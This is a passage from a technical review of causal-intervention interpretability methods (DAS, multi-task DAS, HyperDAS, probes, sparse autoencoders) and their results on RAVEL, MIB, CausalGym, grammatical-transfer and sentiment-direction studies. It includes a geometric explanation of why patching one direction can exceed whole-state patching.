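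|---|---|---|---|
| Paris is in the continent of | Europe | Asia | Cause |
| People in Paris speak | French | French | Isolate |
| Paris is a city in the country of | France | France | Isolate |

*Cause* is the share of patches that change the target attribute to the source's value. *Isolate* is the share that leave the answer about another attribute unchanged, averaged over the other attributes. *Disentangle* is the mean of the two.

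A patch that does nothing gets almost 100% for Isolate and almost 0% for Cause, so its Disentangle score is about 50%. A patch that scores lower is worse than no patch. Averaging can also hide a consistent failure, because a country patch that always changed the language but never the other four attributes would still get 80% for Isolate.

### Training for isolation as well as effect

Plain DAS rewards only a successful change, so it has no reason to avoid directions that also carry other attributes. Huang and colleagues introduced *multi-task DAS*, which adds a penalty for side effects. For the continent in the example above, it learns the subspace that minimises

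−log P(Asia, on the continent question) − average of log P(Paris's own value, on each other question),

where all the probabilities come from the patched model. It learns a separate subspace for each attribute, and nothing forces these subspaces to be perpendicular to one another.

They compared it with several alternatives, patching at the last token of the entity's name. For principal components and sparse autoencoders, they first found features without using labels and then kept those that a linear classifier used to predict the attribute. The adversarial probe searches for directions whose removal makes the attribute hardest for a linear classifier to predict. "Selected neurons" are individual coordinates chosen through training. The table gives percentages for entities that did not appear in training.

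| What the patch copies | Cause, cities | Isolate, cities | Disentangle, cities | Disentangle, all entity types |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Whole state | – | – | – | 40.5 |
| Principal components | 42.2 | 35.2 | 38.7 | 39.5 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 23.7 | 81.9 | 52.8 | 48.6 |
| Adversarial probe subspace | 46.2 | 51.6 | 48.9 | 48.8 |
| Selected neurons | 61.0 | 52.6 | 56.8 | 52.2 |
| Selected neurons, multi-task | 59.9 | 63.8 | 61.8 | 53.7 |
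| DAS subspace | 73.0 | 51.3 | 62.1 | 56.5 |
| Multi-task DAS subspace | 57.1 | 89.8 | 73.4 | 60.1 |

Multi-task DAS did best, but part of its advantage comes from changing less. Compared with plain DAS, it raised Isolate for cities by 38 points and lowered Cause by 16. It did well on continent, with 69% for Cause and 92% for Isolate. Language did much worse on prompt wordings not used in training, where Cause fell from 54% with plain DAS to 20%. The resulting Disentangle score of 55% is barely above the score for making no intervention.

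The probe results again show that a model may not use information in the form a classifier can read. A linear probe on layer 7 identified the continent of unfamiliar cities 96% of the time, but copying the adversarial probe's subspace at layer 16 changed the model's answer about the continent only 21% of the time.

The successful subspaces were also large. Huang and colleagues tried subspaces of 32, 128, 512 and 2,048 dimensions out of 4,096. Multi-task DAS scored well with about 4% of the dimensions, but 512 or 2,048 dimensions worked best for most attributes. These results therefore provide little evidence about whether a single direction represents an attribute.

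### Choosing the tokens automatically

These results are from 2024, and multi-task DAS no longer has the best score on RAVEL. *HyperDAS* (Sun, Huang and colleagues, 2025) surpassed it with a method that chooses the tokens as well as the subspace. Choosing tokens by hand is awkward because a name can span several of them, and the last one may not hold every fact.

HyperDAS is a *hypernetwork*, a network whose output configures an operation on another network. Its inputs are a description, such as "the country of a city", and the target model's states for the base and source prompts. It then scores every pairing of a base token with a source token. During training it can blend several source states, but at test time each source token can be paired with only one base token.

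The hypernetwork also produces a vector *v*, which adjusts a shared 128-dimensional starting subspace by a reflection:

*H* = *I* − 2*vv*ᵀ/(*v* · *v*).

Reflections preserve lengths and angles, so perpendicular unit vectors remain perpendicular unit vectors and the usual patching formula still applies.

A method this flexible could get excellent scores without isolating anything, by patching only when the base prompt asks about the target attribute. Sun and colleagues therefore gave the hypernetwork no access to the part of the base prompt that names the attribute.

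On Llama3-8B, HyperDAS averaged 84.7% on Disentangle, compared with 76.0% for multi-task DAS. For cities, Cause rose from 55.8% to 70.8% and Isolate from 77.9% to 93.9%, so this time both the intended effect and isolation improved. HyperDAS took about 2.4 times as much computation to train. These figures come from training a separate hypernetwork for each type of entity; a single hypernetwork for all five types averaged 80.7% on Disentangle.

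The best version often copied between different token positions. For three-token city names, it usually copied from the last token of the source name to the second-last token of the base name. Such copying is weaker evidence that the model stores the fact in a shared place. But for cities, a version trained to treat base and source alike did just as well, with 76.9% for Cause and 90.9% for Isolate.

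Sun and colleagues found that the vectors *v* for different attributes form separate clusters, and they suggest that the attributes occupy different subspaces. The formula limits how different those subspaces can be. A reflection leaves every direction perpendicular to *v* unchanged, so each adjusted subspace shares at least 127 of its 128 dimensions with the starting one, and the subspaces for country and language share at least 126 with each other. Either the part specific to each attribute is very small, or the choice of tokens helps separate the attributes, and the scores don't show which.

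Sun and colleagues warn that a method this powerful may steer the model instead of interpreting it. A less flexible way to save effort is to narrow down the possible locations before running ordinary DAS. *PLOT* (2026) does this with optimal transport, a technique for matching two distributions. In one comparison, it equalled the 99.1% accuracy of a full DAS search while using less computation.

### Comparing methods across tasks

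RAVEL tests only knowledge about entities. The *Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark* (MIB; Mueller, Geiger and colleagues, 2025) includes a wider range of tasks. One of its two tracks concerns circuits, the sets of components that carry out a task, and the causal-variable track scores methods for finding a named variable inside a state.

The causal-variable track has four kinds of task: the country, continent and language of cities from RAVEL, two sets of multiple-choice questions, the name task in GPT-2 Small, and two-digit addition. No method reliably found the carry in the addition task. The other models are Llama-3.1 8B, Gemma-2 2B and Qwen-2.5 0.5B, but not every model is used for every task. Mueller and colleagues kept only inputs that the model answers correctly. They searched every layer at a few chosen tokens, except in GPT-2, where they used attention heads already known to matter.

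The multiple-choice questions are a good test of whether a method can separate two variables, the position of the right option and its letter. Suppose the right answer is the second option in the base and the fourth in the source, and the two questions use different letters. Copying the position should make the model give the letter of the base's fourth option, while copying the letter should make it give the letter of the source's right answer. On simple questions about the colours of objects, DAS copied the position correctly in 93% of cases in Gemma and 91% in Llama at the best layer. Selected neurons reached 84% and 73%, and sparse autoencoder features reached 65% in both.

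For cities, half the pairs test the patched attribute and half test another, so a patch that does nothing is right at least half the time. The benchmark's original results had no random-subspace control, but Muratore and Mathis (2026) later added one in *Programmable Semantic Interventions*. The table gives percent accuracy for Llama-3.1 8B at the best layer.

| What the patch copies | Continent | Country | Language |
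|---|---|---|---|
| Random subspace | 62 | 51 | 57 |
| Whole state | 62 | 53 | 57 |
| Sparse autoencoder features | 72 | 57 | 57 |
| Principal components | 74 | 54 | 57 |
| Selected neurons | 80 | 59 | 64 |
| DAS subspace | 83 | 64 | 70 |

The random scores for continent are probably higher because many pairs of cities share a continent, so the right answer after the patch is often the one the model was already giving. DAS closes 55% of the gap between the random score and a perfect score for continent, but only 27% for country and 30% for language. Mueller and colleagues call the Llama results weaker but still conclude that the attributes can be separated, which seems generous for country and language.

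DAS has an advantage over sparse autoencoders here because it learns directions for the variable in question, whereas the search over autoencoder features can only select from a fixed set. But the search over neurons has the same restriction and uses the same labels, and on most of the tasks it did about as well as the search over autoencoder features or better. Mueller and colleagues conclude that autoencoder features are no better than neurons for finding variables that a researcher has already named. The comparison doesn't test whether autoencoders help discover features that nobody has thought to name.

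Newer work has improved on these results without settling the question. *C²R* (2026) trains autoencoders to reduce the splitting of one concept across several features, but it scores about the same as its baseline on RAVEL. *From Directions to Regions* (2026) describes states by their local geometry instead of one global set of features. It also learns its features without labels. It beat principal components and sparse autoencoders by 3 to 16 points on the city task, and beat selected neurons in five of six cases.

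The largest gains came from a 2025 competition described in *Findings of the BlackboxNLP 2025 Shared Task* (Arad, Belinkov and colleagues, 2025). One team added nonlinear functions to the training of DAS. Its simpler version reached 89% for continent and 79% for both country and language in Llama, and a version with a small network added did about the same. Arad and colleagues say the small network is absent at test time. If the other nonlinear functions are too, the final patch may still be linear, which would mean the original DAS scored lower partly because its training missed better subspaces. They also caution that an expressive method may learn the variable itself instead of finding it in the model, and they call for more controls.

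### Declaring the answers instead of the algorithm

All the versions of DAS described so far need a high-level model to supply the right answer after each patch. Muratore and Mathis replaced the high-level model with a *semantic program*. The researcher lists the answers a variable can produce and gives a rule for how a patch should change their probabilities. The unpatched model supplies the probabilities of these answers for the base and for the source. Training then looks for a subspace whose patch produces the probabilities that the rule requires.

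For cities, the list contains the names of all the countries, continents and languages, and the rule is

target = *g* × (source probabilities) + (1 − *g*) × (base probabilities),

where *g* is 1 if the base prompt asks about the patched attribute and 0 otherwise. This still states a hypothesis about which answers should change, much as a high-level model does. What the researcher no longer needs is a set of pairs labelled with correct answers.

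Muratore and Mathis's method performed about as well as DAS on the position of multiple-choice answers in Gemma when both methods had the same amount of training. On cities, it scored lower than DAS for every attribute in both models. In Llama, it scored 77% for continent, 63% for country and 67% for language. Muratore and Mathis attribute the lower scores to unclear training targets, because the models often spread their probability over many of the listed names. For continent, the listed name with the highest probability was correct on only 43.8% of prompts.

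The method is more useful when the model's answer is wrong. Muratore and Mathis trained subspaces on school science questions and tested them on 111 pairs in which Gemma answered the source question incorrectly. Patching transferred Gemma's wrong answer 85.9% of the time with their method, compared with 72.1% for a subspace trained on the correct answers. This is an advantage because a patch is supposed to copy what the model computed, right or wrong.

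The list of answers also lets researchers request an answer without a source input. A small linear controller, trained together with the subspace, turns the request into a change within that subspace. On the multiple-choice task, Gemma gave the requested answer 94.8% of the time. With the same kind of controller attached to a finished DAS subspace, the rate was 81.7%, so a subspace that works well for copying a variable is not necessarily the best one for setting it.

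### Why country and language are hard to separate

Huang and colleagues could separate language from continent, but none of their five supervised methods cleanly separated country from language. Patching either one affected the other, and multi-task training did not remove these effects. The model may compute the language from the country, so that changing the country changes the language in later layers even if the two have separate subspaces at the patched layer. That would explain only one direction of the effect, because patching the language should then leave the country unchanged.

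Alternatively, both attributes may be linear but have overlapping directions. An ordinary subspace patch then can't change one without the other, as in the earlier example of gender and language. Poor isolation is therefore evidence against the subspace form of the linear representation hypothesis, but much weaker evidence against the reading form. Linear probes at layer 7 identified the country of unfamiliar cities 78% of the time and the language 60% of the time.

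The test may also require a separation that the model never needed to learn. Country determines continent, so a patch that moves Paris to Japan but leaves it in Europe describes a city that can't exist. A model that stored the city's identity and looked up each fact later could answer every ordinary question correctly and still fail this test. A patch that passes is more impressive because the model has to keep apart two facts that always go together in its training data.

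Correlation can't be the whole explanation. Latitude and longitude are the least correlated of the pairs that Huang and colleagues discuss, yet they were also hard to separate, and HyperDAS selected very similar subspaces for them. Both are numbers, so the model may encode them in much the same way.

How well the attributes separate also depends on the layer. For the country subspace in Llama2-7B, Isolate rose from about 50% at layer 8 to 80% at layer 16, while Cause was already fairly high at layer 8. A claim that an attribute has its own subspace is therefore incomplete without the layer.

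It may also need to name the inputs, because an average score can combine cases where a patch nearly always works with others where it nearly always fails. In *Bucketing the Good Apples*, Li, Tan and colleagues (2026) look for large groups of inputs in which at least 98% of pairs can be patched correctly in both directions, then train a classifier to predict which new inputs belong to the group.

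In Li and colleagues' simplest example, GPT-2 Small learns to compute "(A and B) or C". A subspace that seemed to hold the final answer had an accuracy of about 78%. The patches worked among inputs for which "A and B" was false. The answer for those inputs is C, so the patches could succeed even if the subspace tracked only C. Li and colleagues also applied the method to facts from RAVEL. The same analysis could show whether a subspace for a city's language works for some groups of cities or is equally unreliable for all of them.

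## Number and gender in grammar: does one direction serve many sentences and languages?

Grammatical number should be easier to isolate than a fact about a city. In English it has only two values, and a verb must agree with its subject however many words come between them. If language models store any feature along a single direction, number is a good candidate. Researchers can test the same direction on many kinds of sentences and in several languages.

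### Twenty-nine tasks in CausalGym

Arora, Jurafsky and Potts (2024), in *CausalGym*, built a benchmark of 29 grammatical tasks, 28 of them adapted from an existing test suite called SyntaxGym. Each task has a template that generates pairs of sentences differing in one feature and requiring different next words:

- The author near the senators → is
- The authors near the senators → are

Both members of a pair are grammatical, and "senators" stays the same, so a model can't get both right by agreeing with the nearest noun. Other tasks test gender ("John walked because he", "Jane walked because she"), words such as "any" and "ever" that need a negative or similar context, and questions.

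Arora and colleagues used the Pythia models, a family that all trained on the same text in the same order, in sizes from 14 million to 6.9 billion parameters. At every layer, and at the last token of each region of the template, they chose a direction using 400 training examples and tested the rank-one patch on 100 new ones. Their score is the change in log odds:

score = log [P(source answer) / P(base answer)] with the patch − the same quantity without it.

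This score is the numerator of the recovery formula given earlier. A score of 3.4 means the patch multiplies the odds of the source answer by about 30. They kept the score at the best position in each layer, then averaged these scores over layers. Information that affects the answer has to pass through the residual stream of some word at every layer, so a good method should find it at every layer.

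Wu and colleagues had shown that DAS can also promote arbitrary answers such as "dog" and "give". Arora and colleagues therefore repeated the experiment as a control, replacing each task's two answers with these words. They subtracted the control score from the original score at each place before taking the best position.

| Direction from | 14M, original | 14M, corrected | 6.9B, original | 6.9B, corrected |
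|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 3.94 | 1.84 | 9.95 | 2.48 |
| Linear probe | 1.16 | 1.38 | 3.42 | 3.79 |
| Difference of means | 1.04 | 1.24 | 2.91 | 2.85 |
| First principal component | 0.48 | 0.54 | 1.81 | 1.50 |
| Random vector | 0.03 | 0.08 | 0.01 | 0.02 |

Before the correction, DAS does best by a wide margin at every model size. After it, DAS does best only in the three smallest models, and the probe does best from 160 million parameters upward. In the largest model, DAS also does worse than the difference of means.

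However, the correction doesn't treat the methods equally. A probe and a difference of means depend only on how the sentences divide into two classes, so the control tests the same direction on different words. DAS trains a new direction for "dog" and "give", so its corrected score measures how freely the method can fit a direction. A particular DAS direction for "is" and "are" could be right even if DAS can also find one for "dog" and "give".

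Patching the whole state gives another reference point. These are the uncorrected scores for three tasks in the 31-million-parameter model:

| Task | DAS | Probe | Difference of means | First principal component | Whole state |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number: The guard(s) that the customers hated is/are | 4.44 | 3.95 | 3.42 | 0.26 | 4.02 |
| Gender: John/Jane walked because he/she | 2.50 | 1.74 | 0.52 | 0.13 | 2.04 |
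| Negation: No/The consultant that the taxi driver has helped has ever/never | 6.39 | 2.34 | 2.28 | 1.52 | 2.34 |

For number, patching along the probe's direction has 98% of the effect of patching the whole state, even though the probe was not trained on how the model's output responds to a patch. This is strong evidence that a single direction carries nearly all of the number information at those places that affects the output. The gender result is weaker, since the probe's direction has 85% of the whole-state effect and the difference of means has only 25%.

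For negation, the DAS direction has nearly three times the effect of the whole state. DAS can also produce a large effect on a task the model hasn't learned. On a similar "ever" task, the 14-million-parameter model was right only 38% of the time. Patching its whole state scored 0.10, but DAS scored 5.50. The correction lowers the DAS score to 1.13, which is still far too high for a feature the model barely uses.

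### Where the information moves

The scores also show which words carry a feature at each layer. In the 1-billion-parameter Pythia, Arora and colleagues traced the negation that allows "any" to follow "No athlete that loved the ministers has landed". The effect moves from "No" to "that" in the early layers, to "has" in the middle layers, and to "landed" in the later ones. The model therefore passes the feature from word to word instead of retrieving it directly from "No" when it reaches the last word.

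Checkpoints saved during training show how the chain forms. At step 1,000, the feature goes directly from the first word to the end. By step 2,000 it also passes through "has", and by step 3,000 through "that". Arora and colleagues conclude that the mechanism develops in stages. Kumon and Yanaka (2026), in *Fine-Grained Analysis of Shared Syntactic Mechanisms in Language Models*, patched whole states in the same model on questions and related constructions, and found that the effects grew steadily during training. The two findings are compatible if new positions join the chain at particular times and their effects then grow gradually.

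DAS and the probe largely identify the same positions as important, so the maps of those positions are more trustworthy than the size of the DAS scores. But DAS also found some effect in the untrained model.

CausalGym's models are now old, and the Mechanistic Interpretability Benchmark has since compared methods on newer ones. CausalGym's score and its settings for training DAS are still in use, including in most of the studies below. CausalGym chose a separate direction for every task, so it couldn't show whether models use the same direction for number after a relative clause and number after a prepositional phrase. The studies below address that question.

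### What transfer can show

To test whether a direction generalizes, researchers can learn it on one construction and apply it unchanged to another. Under the earlier approximation, patching *v* in the new construction changes the logit difference by (*v* · *Δ*)(*v* · *g*). For the direction to transfer, the new inputs must therefore differ along *v*, and the new outputs must respond to *v* in the same way.

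Suppose the new construction has its own direction *b*, which accounts for both the input difference and the response. Patching along *v* then has (*v* · *b*)² times the effect of patching along *b*. Half the effect transfers if the two directions are 45 degrees apart, and about 10% transfers if they are 72 degrees apart. For two random directions in a 2,000-dimensional space, the average is 0.05%, so transfer can be far above chance even if the two constructions mostly use different directions. The size of the transfer therefore matters as much as its statistical significance.

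Transfer is better evidence of a general feature than high accuracy on one template, because a direction that depends on the template's wording should fail elsewhere. But transfer is weaker evidence that the network normally uses the direction, because an artefact like Makelov and colleagues' MLP direction can also transfer.

### Questions, clefts and relative clauses

"I know that the man liked" needs an object such as "him", but "I know who the man liked" can end there, because "who" already serves as the object. Linguists call "who" the *filler* and the empty position after "liked" the *gap*. The same relation occurs in relative clauses, clefts ("It was the boy that the man liked") and topicalisation ("Actually, the boy the man liked"). Many theories of grammar treat these constructions as one phenomenon.

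Boguraev, Potts and Mahowald (2025), in *Causal Interventions Reveal Shared Structure Across English Filler-Gap Constructions*, tested whether Pythia models represent different filler-gap constructions in a shared way. They trained single directions on six constructions and tested them on a seventh. One control tested the directions on subject–verb agreement, which has no gap. The other used the same answer words without a filler, contrasting verbs that need an object with verbs that don't. At every position in single-clause sentences, the directions transferred significantly better to the held-out construction than to either control.

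They also varied whether the missing object was a person ("who") or a thing ("what"). Their regression for the 1.4-billion-parameter model implies these average scores, taking the best layer at each position:

| Tested on | At the filler | At the verb |
|---|---|---|
| Training constructions, same kind of object | 4.0 | 11.6 |
| Held-out construction, same kind of object | 2.0 | 10.8 |
| Training constructions, other kind of object | 1.2 | 7.1 |
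| Held-out construction, other kind of object | 0.5 | 6.8 |

At the verb, 94% of the effect transfers to a new construction, compared with only 49% at the filler. The model may represent the constructions differently at first and more similarly by the time it has to predict the next word. Changing "who" to "what" reduces transfer more than changing the construction does, although grammatical theories usually treat the two words alike. Part of that reduction may come from the answers, because the alternative to a gap also changes from "him" to "it".

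Transfer was also uneven. Directions from common constructions tended to work on rare ones, and rare constructions benefited most from directions trained elsewhere. Boguraev and colleagues suggest that rare constructions appear too seldom in training data for models to develop separate mechanisms for them. A sample of 16,622 sentences contained 308 embedded questions like "I know who the man liked" but only six pseudo-clefts ("Who the man liked was"). However, directions from relative clauses, the most common construction, transferred poorly to the others, and topicalisation, among the rarest, benefited little from directions trained elsewhere. Boguraev and colleagues explain these exceptions by saying that both constructions are unlike the others, but they proposed this after seeing the results, and seven constructions are too few to test it.

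Adding a clause weakened the transfer. In "I know who the nurse said that the man liked", a direction found in single-clause sentences was effective up to "nurse", lost much of its effect at "said", and recovered only partly by "liked". A feature that only recorded "there is an unfilled gap" should have kept its effect throughout.

Boguraev and Mahowald (2026), in *Causal Drawbridges*, applied the method to sentences where grammar seems to block the gap. "I know what she looked down and saw" sounds fine, but "I know what she hates art and loves" doesn't. People's ratings vary continuously between such extremes, and the preferences of 25 language models correlated with these ratings at 0.54 to 0.80. In three small models, a direction learned from plain questions had more effect on sentences where the model predicted a gap more strongly. Boguraev and Mahowald conclude that the ordinary mechanism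 operates in these sentences but something blocks it to varying degrees.

The correlation is less informative than it seems. If swapping "that" for "what" hardly changes a model's predictions in a blocked sentence, then even copying the whole state may have little effect there. Comparing each direction with a whole-state patch would show whether the direction accounts for a constant share of the whole-state effect.

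They also trained directions that make blocked sentences behave like acceptable ones. They then sorted 100,000 book fragments by where GPT-2's activation at the word "and" fell along one such direction. Phrases like "crept up and stolen" fell at the acceptable end and "books and papers" at the other. This suggests that GPT-2 distinguishes an "and" that links steps of one event from an "and" that lists things. But the two training groups also differed in vocabulary. A simple classifier using only word vectors for the first verb phrase separated all 16 training phrases, so the direction may track the kind of verb instead.

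### Does the direction survive new words?

Kumon and Yanaka present the main evidence against these learned directions. They trained rank-one DAS on 200 sentence pairs per construction, a number they took from CausalGym. They then tested it on one set with the training vocabulary and template, and another with entirely different words and a second template. The learned directions failed to generalise to the second set, whereas whole-state patches gave consistent results on both.

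Patching whole states and the outputs of individual components showed that questions, clefts and relative clauses rely on the same few attention heads in the 1-billion-parameter Pythia. Scaling up the outputs of three of these heads improved or maintained the model's accuracy on a separate grammar benchmark for sentences with gaps. For "any" and "ever", the important components differed between constructions.

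Whole-state patching doesn't learn a direction, so it can't overfit, but it also can't show that constructions share one. Two constructions could use the same heads and still store the feature along different directions. The failure on new words is evidence against the particular directions that DAS learned from a small dataset, but a shared direction might still exist. Since probes did well on number in CausalGym, testing a probe's direction on the same new sentences would be a good way to look for it.

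### Fifteen languages

The new answer words in *Causal Interventions Reveal Typologically Organized Syntactic Mechanisms in Multilingual Language Models* partly address that objection. The study trained single directions in one language and tested them in others, using four models with 1 to 3.4 billion parameters. It covered number agreement in 12 languages, the gender of pronouns in 13 and filler-gap questions in seven. Together, these tests span 15 languages, including English, Galician, Romanian, Farsi, Korean and Chinese.

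Two controls kept the learned direction fixed. One measured its effect on unrelated answers such as "dog" and "give", and the other tested it on a different grammatical task. These controls test the learned direction, whereas CausalGym's tests what else DAS could have learned. Transfer between languages was significantly higher than either control for all three tasks, at every position and in every model.

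The third test replaced the answers with new grammatical ones, such as "has" and "have" for "is" and "are". Transfer exceeded the unrelated-answer control in all 12 combinations of model and position for number, but in only four for filler-gap questions. The study attributes the weaker filler-gap result partly to testing few languages and partly to how it normalised the scores. It found no suitable replacement for gendered pronouns, so the claim that the direction represents an abstract feature is best supported for number.

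Directions transferred better between grammatically similar languages. An increase of one standard deviation in grammatical distance lowered the score by 0.43 to 0.58 for number, 0.32 to 0.50 for gender, and 0.54 to 1.04 for filler-gap questions. A drop of 0.5 means that the factor by which the patch multiplies the odds is about 40% smaller. This gradual decline fits partly overlapping directions better than a single direction common to all languages. Language family was a less reliable guide, since transfer within families was significantly higher than transfer overall in only 13 of 36 comparisons.

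It isn't clear what causes transfer between similar languages. Grammatical distance correlates with how many tokens and related words two languages have in common, and the study had too few languages to separate these influences. Shared tokens can't be the whole explanation, because transfer also occurred between languages with different scripts. The amount of training data didn't have the effect that Boguraev and colleagues had proposed for common and rare constructions. Languages that were the best sources of transfer also tended to be the best targets, and these were usually the ones most similar to the rest of the sample.

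Even when a direction transfers successfully, it reveals only the contrast in its training pairs. A direction learned from English singulars and plurals can't show how a model represents the dual, a third grammatical number that Arabic uses for exactly two things.

### Which pronoun, and for what reason?

A verb's number depends on its subject, but a model can choose a pronoun for several reasons. Suppose a text refers to a technician as "they" and a customer as "she", then needs another pronoun for the technician. The model could reuse the technician's pronoun ("they"), repeat the most recent one ("she"), or follow a stereotype about the occupation ("he"). *A Mechanistic Understanding of Pronoun Fidelity in LLMs* looked for a variable corresponding to each option in six models. It used Boundless DAS, which learns how many dimensions to use, so it doesn't test whether one direction is enough.

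In an initial search over layers, the best interchange accuracies were 62–100% for the technician's own pronoun, 64–100% for the latest pronoun and 60–90% for the stereotype. But the search used mixed examples in which two variables often predicted the same word. On the datasets meant to isolate each variable, accuracies were 52–93% for the technician's own pronoun, 70–89% for the latest pronoun and 38–95% for the stereotype. Gemma-2-9B's accuracy for the technician's own pronoun fell from 100% to 52%.

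The study then tested each learned subspace on the datasets for the other variables. The subspace for the latest pronoun behaved differently from the other two, which overlapped. The subspace for the technician's own pronoun was never the best of the three on the dataset designed to isolate that variable, and in four of the six models the subspace for the latest pronoun did better. The dataset's design may partly explain this, since the source text in the example given contains only one pronoun, which is both the technician's own and the latest.

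A weighted combination of the three variables reproduced the models' pronoun probabilities with a similarity of 91.5–99.5%. This figure comes from whole-state patches, so it is not evidence about the learned subspaces. It is also less impressive because the technician's own pronoun alone gave 70–98%. Leaving that variable out hardly changed the result and sometimes improved it.

Experiments on attention heads gave more direct evidence of separate routes. In the smallest OLMo-2 model, switching off 11 heads that carry the technician's own pronoun lowered accuracy from 94% to 16%, while switching off 11 random heads lowered it by only seven points. Copying the latest pronoun depended on many heads with small effects. In Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5-7B, switching off the heads selected for this copying raised accuracy. The study concludes that the two routes compete, and that weakening the copying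 route can make a model produce the correct pronoun instead of repeating the latest one.

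## Sentiment: when one direction changes the output more than the whole state

It is harder to determine whether a passage is positive or negative than whether a noun is singular, because sentiment comes in degrees, thousands of words can express it, and a negation can reverse it. *Linear Representations of Sentiment in Large Language Models* (Tigges, Hollinsworth and colleagues, 2023) nevertheless reports good evidence that a single direction carries sentiment. But by one puzzling score, patching the learned direction seemed to change the output more than copying the whole state would.

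### Five ways to find the direction

The training prompts follow the template "I thought this movie was ADJECTIVE, I VERBed it. Conclusion: This movie is". The adjective and verb are either both positive or both negative, and the model should continue with a word such as "great" or "terrible". Tigges and colleagues derived a direction from the residual-stream states at the adjective in five ways: the difference of class means, a linear probe, the first principal component, k-means and DAS. K-means sorts the states into two clusters without using labels, and the direction is the line between the cluster centres. DAS was trained to maximise the logit difference.

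In the first layer of GPT-2 Small, these directions had cosine similarities of 0.73 to 0.99 with one another, and at most 0.02 with a random direction. Tigges and colleagues consider them noisy estimates of the same direction, though the noise is not negligible, since the DAS and k-means directions (similarity 0.73) are 43 degrees apart. The directions also worked on ordinary web text, where GPT-4's judgement of the sentiment agreed with the reading for 78–89% of the tokens with the most extreme readings. The readings also responded to context. In 27 examples with negation, such as "You never fail", the reading at the negated word switched to the opposite sentiment between the first and tenth layers in 78–100% of cases, depending on the method.

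The patching tests used Pythia-1.4b and two sets of prompts. One set used the template with new adjectives. The other had 460 pairs of phrases from real film reviews in the Stanford Sentiment Treebank, and the model classified all of these phrases correctly. The table shows each method's recovery at its best layer and the share of answers it reversed there.

| Direction from | Template, recovery | Template, answers reversed | Reviews, recovery | Reviews, answers reversed |
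|---|---|---|---|---|
| DAS | 109.8% | 100.0% | 47.0% | 53.5% |
| Difference of means | 73.9% | 81.8% | 27.5% | 17.4% |
| Linear probe | 71.1% | 86.4% | 30.8% | 16.8% |
| k-means | 67.2% | 72.7% | 22.1% | 14.8% |
| First principal component | 62.7% | 72.7% | 17.8% | 12.3% |
| Random | 0.4% | 0.0% | 0.1% | 0.6% |

The middle four rows are the best evidence for a sentiment direction, because those methods did not have access to the model's output. They still recovered 63–74% of the logit difference on the template and 18–31% on real reviews. DAS did better on both, but it seems to have partly fitted the template. When Tigges and colleagues increased its subspace from one dimension to two and then three, its template score stayed at about 110%, while its score on reviews fell from 47% to 43% and then 36%.

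They also removed the DAS direction from Pythia-2.8b as it classified reviews. They chose reviews that contained a comma and that the model classified correctly. Removing the direction at every token and layer cut the logit difference by 71% and lowered accuracy from 100% to 62%, where chance is 50%. Removing random directions changed both by less than 1%. Removing the DAS direction only at the commas lowered accuracy by 18 points, almost half as much as removing it everywhere.

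Commas have no sentiment of their own, so the model apparently collects the sentiment of a phrase at the comma that follows it. A second experiment, on short stories about people who love or hate parties, supports this. Patching only the information that attention heads take from the commas lowered the logit difference by 37%, compared with 38% for patching what they take from the phrases before the commas. In a version with full stops, adding 22 irrelevant tokens after each phrase made the full stops slightly more important than the phrases.

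These results don't show that the model has only one sentiment feature. Tigges and colleagues acknowledge that their direction may be just the main component of several more specific ones. *Usage-Modulated Sentiment Representations in Large Language Models* (2026) investigates this possibility using pairs of texts that describe the same event with different sentiment. It tests whether the way a text is used changes the difference between the model's states for the two texts in ways that a shared direction doesn't capture.

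### The puzzle of 109.8%

The 109.8% in the table is odd because the code patches the direction at every position of a layer. Copying the whole state at all those positions reproduces the source run and scores exactly 100%, so one direction out of 2,048 appears to change the output more than all of them together.

Tigges and colleagues warned that DAS might overfit or push states off-distribution. In November 2026, Tanyel and Ayvaz showed that patching one direction can change the output more than patching the whole state even when neither happens. Simple geometry, together with a training loss that favours large effects, can produce this result.

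### Why a part can exceed the whole

As before, *Δ* is the difference *h_s* − *h_b* and *g* is the gradient of the logit difference. A small step *s* of the state changes the logit difference by about *g* · *s*. Copying the whole state is the step *Δ*, so its effect is *g* · *Δ*. Patching along a unit vector *v* is the step (*v* · *Δ*)*v*, which gives the approximation from earlier:

(*g* · *v*)(*v* · *Δ*).

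Now take a full set of perpendicular unit vectors *v*₁, *v*₂, …, one for each dimension of the state. The difference *Δ* is the sum of its components along them, *Δ* = (*v*₁ · *Δ*)*v*₁ + (*v*₂ · *Δ*)*v*₂ + …. Taking the dot product with *g* gives

*g* · *Δ* = (*g* · *v*₁)(*v*₁ · *Δ*) + (*g* · *v*₂)(*v*₂ · *Δ*) + ….

The left side is the effect of copying the whole state, and each term on the right is the effect of patching one direction. So, to first order, the effects of patching perpendicular directions add up to the effect of copying the whole state. One direction can have a larger effect than the whole state only if the effects of the others add up to a negative number, meaning that together they push the output back towards the base answer.

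Tanyel and Ayvaz give an example with two coordinates. The inputs differ only in the first, so *Δ* = (1, 0), but the output responds to both, with *g* = (1, 1). Copying the whole state has an effect of 1, and so does patching along (1, 0). The vector halfway between *Δ* and *g* is *v* = (0.924, 0.383). Its effect is

(0.924 + 0.383) × 0.924 = 1.207.

The perpendicular direction, (−0.383, 0.924), has an effect of 0.541 × (−0.383) = −0.207, and the two effects add up to 1 as they should.

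This patch moves the state by (0.854, 0.354), so it changes the second coordinate, which is the same in both inputs. The remaining step, (0.146, −0.354), has a negative effect only because it moves that coordinate back. The network has no separate mechanism that opposes the feature. The halfway vector also isolates the feature no better than (1, 0) does, although its effect is 21% larger.

The size of the possible excess depends on the angle *θ* between *Δ* and *g*. If *v* lies between them at an angle *φ* from *Δ*, its effect is proportional to cos *φ* cos(*θ* − *φ*), which is largest when *φ* = *θ*/2. Dividing by the effect of the whole state gives

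largest effect / whole-state effect = ½(1 + 1/cos *θ*).

This ratio is 1.21 at 45 degrees, 1.5 at 60 and 3.4 at 80. At 90 degrees, as in the earlier example with *g* = (0, 1), the whole state has no effect but the halfway vector still has an effect of ½. The disconnected and dormant directions in the dispute over GPT-2 have this geometry, so that case is the extreme end of a range that includes smaller excesses at smaller angles.

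The same learned direction *v* is used for every pair. To first order, its mean effect is *v* · *Mv*, where *M* is the average over pairs of ½(*gΔ*ᵀ + *Δg*ᵀ). The eigenvectors of *M* are perpendicular directions, and their eigenvalues are the mean effects of patching along them. To this order, the largest eigenvalue is therefore the largest mean effect that any single direction can have, and the eigenvalues add up to the mean effect of copying the whole state. Researchers can calculate the eigenvalues before training a direction.

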